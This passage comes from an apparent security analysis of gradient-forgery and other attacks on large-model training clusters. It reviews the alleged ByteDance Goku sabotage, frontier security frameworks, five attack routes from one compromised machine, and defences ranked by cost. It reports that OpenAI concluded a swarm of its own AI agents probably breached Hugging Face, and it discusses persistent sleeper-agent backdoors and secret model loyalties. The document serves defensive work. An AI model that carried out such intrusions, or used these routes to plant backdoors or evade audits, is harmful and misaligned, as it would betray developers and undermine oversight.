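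A document that three named colleagues vouch for alleges much more extensive interference, lasting four months and affecting two projects. One was a research project using fewer than 100 GPUs, and the other was Goku, a video generation model that ByteDance considered strategically important. Between May and July 2024, Goku's training often failed in ways that the team could not reliably reproduce. Engineers reran jobs on different machines and had to consider the hardware, data, settings and code as possible causes. Even when training recovered after a change, they could not tell whether they had fixed the problem. According to the document, Tian took part in the debugging meetings.

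On 30 July, a team member happened to notice that code on one machine had been altered, including code in the DataLoader, the part of the PyTorch training software that feeds data to the model. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day, the team found files in Tian's personal directory that they suspected he had used for sabotage, including some that dealt with gradients. 凤凰网 confirmed that the three colleagues had worked at ByteDance, but neither the company nor Tian responded to its questions about the new claims.

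If the document is right, the case resembles the attack by one subverted machine in that the changes were on individual machines, the symptoms looked like ordinary faults, and the team found the cause by luck. But the aim was apparently to disrupt colleagues' work, not to plant a backdoor. It's also unclear what the gradient-related files did, or whether anyone ran them.

### Other incidents

No other public incident up to October 2026 clearly involved forged gradients either. Two well-known cases show what insiders and intruders have taken instead.

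In January 2026, a jury found former Google engineer Linwei Ding guilty of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. A judge later threw out the convictions for economic espionage but upheld those for theft of trade secrets, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Ding did not sabotage anything, but an attacker could learn from such documents how a developer divides a model among machines, knowledge that a gradient attack requires.

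In July 2026, an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. Shortly afterwards, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI later concluded that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack, so an intruder in a training cluster could be an AI agent.

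The lack of known gradient attacks is weak evidence that none has happened. ByteDance kept its case quiet for about two months. The interference was discovered only because it was crude enough to make training fail, which a successful backdoor would not do.

### What security frameworks protect

The framework that AI developers cite most often deals with the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker that a developer's defences should withstand. Because the levels apply to keeping weights secret, the comparable attacks on a training run in the last column below are inferences.

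| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Comparable attack on training |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logging in with a leaked password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Using a known flaw in an unpatched server |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Editing files on a training machine, as in the ByteDance case |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Using an unknown flaw to enter an attested machine after boot |
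| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Altering chips or firmware before delivery |

For SL5, RAND assumes an attack by about a thousand experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. It expected developers to need years to reach SL5, and probably help from government security agencies. An attacker like the one RAND describes could subvert one training machine, but could probably also reach the dataset, the code or the weights.

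Much of what RAND recommends would also protect gradients. Giving fewer people access to the machines, monitoring insiders and running models inside confidential virtual machines all make a server harder to subvert.

Other measures protect only against theft. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit. A false gradient never leaves the cluster, so the limit doesn't stop it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also treats security mainly as preventing the theft of weights, and recommends protection in line with RAND's levels for particular dangerous capabilities.

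Governments have paid more attention to integrity, but mostly to that of data. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the American agencies CISA, NSA and FBI and foreign partners, lists maliciously modified data as one of three main risks and recommends digital signatures and records of where data came from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by the American standards institute NIST, covers participants who send malicious model updates, but mainly in federated learning.

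None of these documents argues that false gradients are harmless. Their priorities are reasonable for most developers, because someone who steals the weights gets a working model immediately, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Someone who corrupts training gains less and cannot be sure the attack will work.

### Five routes from one machine

An attacker who has taken over one training machine could forge gradients or use the machine to reach other targets. The ratings in this table are inferences from the attack experiments and the ByteDance case, not measured probabilities.

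| Route | Further access needed | Chance of being noticed | How long the effect lasts | Cheapest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging gradients | None, but a pipeline limits what one server can do | Low if the changes are small | Later training may erase it | Repeating a random sample of steps |
| Poisoning shared data | Write access to the dataset | Low before the developer signs the data, high afterwards | Later training may erase it | A signed list of hashes |
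| Changing training code | None for one machine, write access to shared code for all of them | Low on one machine, higher in reviewed code | Until someone restores the code, though the model may keep the damage | Comparing installed files with approved hashes |
| Altering a checkpoint | Write access to storage | Low without hashes, high with them | Permanent if it is the final checkpoint | Hashing each checkpoint when the system saves it |
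| Stealing weights | A way to send data out | Depends on who watches outgoing traffic | Permanent | Limits on outgoing traffic |

Poisoning the dataset has much the same effect as poisoning one replica's text, but the attacker doesn't need to keep control of a machine and may never need to control one at all. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a few hundred poisoned web pages might be enough for a simple backdoor. If that many get through the developer's filters, the developer's own software will spread them across the replicas.

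Changing the code is the most flexible route. A change in the shared repository reaches every machine, but other engineers may read it, and the version history shows who made it. A change to an installed library on one machine affects less of the run but avoids both checks. According to the colleagues' document, someone did this at ByteDance. Code review would not have caught it, because the reviewed copy was unchanged. A program on another machine that compared the installed files with approved hashes could have found the altered DataLoader much earlier, as long as the intruder could not falsify what the compromised machine reported.

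An altered checkpoint takes effect only when the run restarts from it, but restarts are common. Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, almost eight a day, so an attacker who can write to storage would rarely have to wait long. The best target is the final checkpoint, once all training and safety tests are done, because no later step could weaken or reveal the backdoor.

How much of the model a thief could steal from one server depends on the layout of the run. In Llama 3's main layout, one server held about 25 billion of the 405 billion parameters, or 51 GB in 16-bit numbers. If a control limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, copying those parameters would take about 11 hours and give the thief a sixteenth of the model. Copying the whole model at that speed would take seven and a half days. In Nvidia's pipeline-free layout, one machine handles most of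 the weights outside the experts, so that machine would be a better target for a thief.

An attacker with a choice would therefore rarely start with gradients. But the other four routes either change a stored file or send data out of the cluster, and a developer can check for both. By contrast, the system adds a false gradient to the others and discards it within seconds, so engineers could not examine it later unless someone had recorded it separately, even if they suspected the machine.

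### Reasons to give it low priority

RAND, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concentrate on theft and do not explicitly compare it with forged gradients, so the view that gradient integrity can wait is mostly implicit. An argument for their priorities would start with the easier ways to corrupt a run. If a developer lets engineers edit installed libraries without leaving a trace, it gains little from a sophisticated test of gradients, because an attacker would edit the library instead.

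The attacker also faces much uncertainty. Nobody has shown that a complex backdoor planted through one replica's gradients would survive the rest of pretraining and then post-training. To rehearse the attack at full scale, the attacker would need a frontier model and a cluster to train it on. An outsider attacking an unreleased model would usually lack the starting weights that Ersoy and colleagues used to prepare their pipeline backdoor. A state agency might accept this uncertainty for a chance to control a rival's model, but most criminals would probably prefer to steal something they can sell.

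Computational overhead is an argument against recomputing everything three times or running the coordinate-wise median at every step, but not against hashing files or repeating about 1% of the work.

### Reasons to give it more

The most serious concern is a backdoor that lasts, like the ones Hubinger and colleagues put into Claude models. If safety training can't remove a backdoor and tests of the finished model can't find it, the developer has to prevent it during training. This reasoning applies equally to poisoned data and altered code, so it supports protecting the whole training process, and protecting gradients once the easier routes of attack are closed.

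Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take threats to integrity especially seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They worry that a few people, perhaps including a developer's own leaders, could give AI systems secret loyalties and use them to seize power. They don't focus on gradients, and company leaders would have simpler ways to change a model. But their argument suggests that a hidden loyalty in a model that a government or army uses could do far more damage than a leaked copy of the weights.

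The other argument is that developers already lose time to faulty chips, and some of the tools for catching them would also help against an attacker. ByteDance's fault detector, AEGIS, found 18 incidents over 35 million GPU-hours. Its 0.86% slowdown comes to roughly 300,000 GPU-hours, or 17,000 per incident, which is about 1.7 hours on a job with 10,000 GPUs. AEGIS saved time overall if the faults it found would otherwise have wasted more than 17,000 GPU-hours each on average.

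That seems likely for faults that stop a run, since ByteDance's engineers once spent more than eight hours looking for a few bad GPUs. But only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. If the other 15 would have done no harm, the break-even point rises to ten hours per incident. Ma and colleagues found that many faulty servers still produced good models, so the reliability argument is plausible but unproven.

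It also covers only part of the security problem, because AEGIS assumes the machine it runs on is not malicious. The work around it is still useful for security, such as making calculations reproducible, recording results for each worker and keeping spare machines ready. Once a developer has these for reliability, adding random audits costs much less.

Audits can be judged in a similar way. A spare replica that constantly repeats other replicas' work would add 1/128, or 0.8%, to the cost of training with Llama 3's main layout. If a backdoor would force the developer to retrain the model from scratch, the spare replica would be worth its cost by preventing this in more than one run out of 128. Nobody knows whether attacks are that common. But if the developer has already released the model, retraining may be the smallest part of the damage, and the break-even rate would be lower.

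### Defences in order of cost

The defences that need the least compute and storage authenticate data, files and messages. In Llama 3's main layout, one replica's text for one step is 131,072 tokens, or about half a megabyte, which a computer can hash in a fraction of a millisecond. A manifest with a 32-byte hash for every replica at every planned step would take about 5 GB. Attestation keys tie each message to a particular machine, and login records can tie changes on that machine to a person, as they apparently did at ByteDance.

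These measures block or limit most of the easier attacks, so they deserve priority even if a developer doubts that anyone will ever forge a gradient. They will not stop an intruder who controls an approved machine and uses its keys.

Statistics for each worker come next. Those that an attacker can't fake require the receivers to collect every replica's gradient separately, which could add 1.4 seconds to a six-second step in Llama 3's network. Doing this in one step out of 100 would reduce the average slowdown to about 0.2%. But a test that needs 2,800 separate measurements to detect a steady 1% bias would then take 280,000 steps, or about 19 days. As with audits, the receivers would also have to choose which steps to measure only after the workers had committed to their gradients.

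Sampled replay takes somewhat more resources, because the developer needs a spare replica and reproducible calculations. It gives better evidence than statistics, and it might have saved the Goku team time. The engineers reran failed jobs, which sometimes then worked, so they learned little about the original failure. If they had recorded each machine's inputs and outputs, they could have repeated the failed calculation on a clean machine. A developer should also repeat any step that the statistics flag, because random audits would usually miss a very short attack.

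Robust aggregation is the lowest-priority defence for a company training in its own data centre. In Llama 3's network, it could make every training step up to a quarter longer. From the first step onward, it limits large errors even before anyone has identified the worker responsible, but it does not reliably stop small errors that consistently push the model in one direction.

This order applies when the developer owns the machines and can decide who touches them. In a run with anonymous participants, anyone can join with modified software, so forging a gradient becomes the easiest attack instead of one of the hardest. Gorbunov et al. and the Templar project therefore built checks on each contribution into training from the start. A developer that rents servers from several cloud companies falls in between, and may want to start random audits earlier because it can't check who has physical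 access to the machines.
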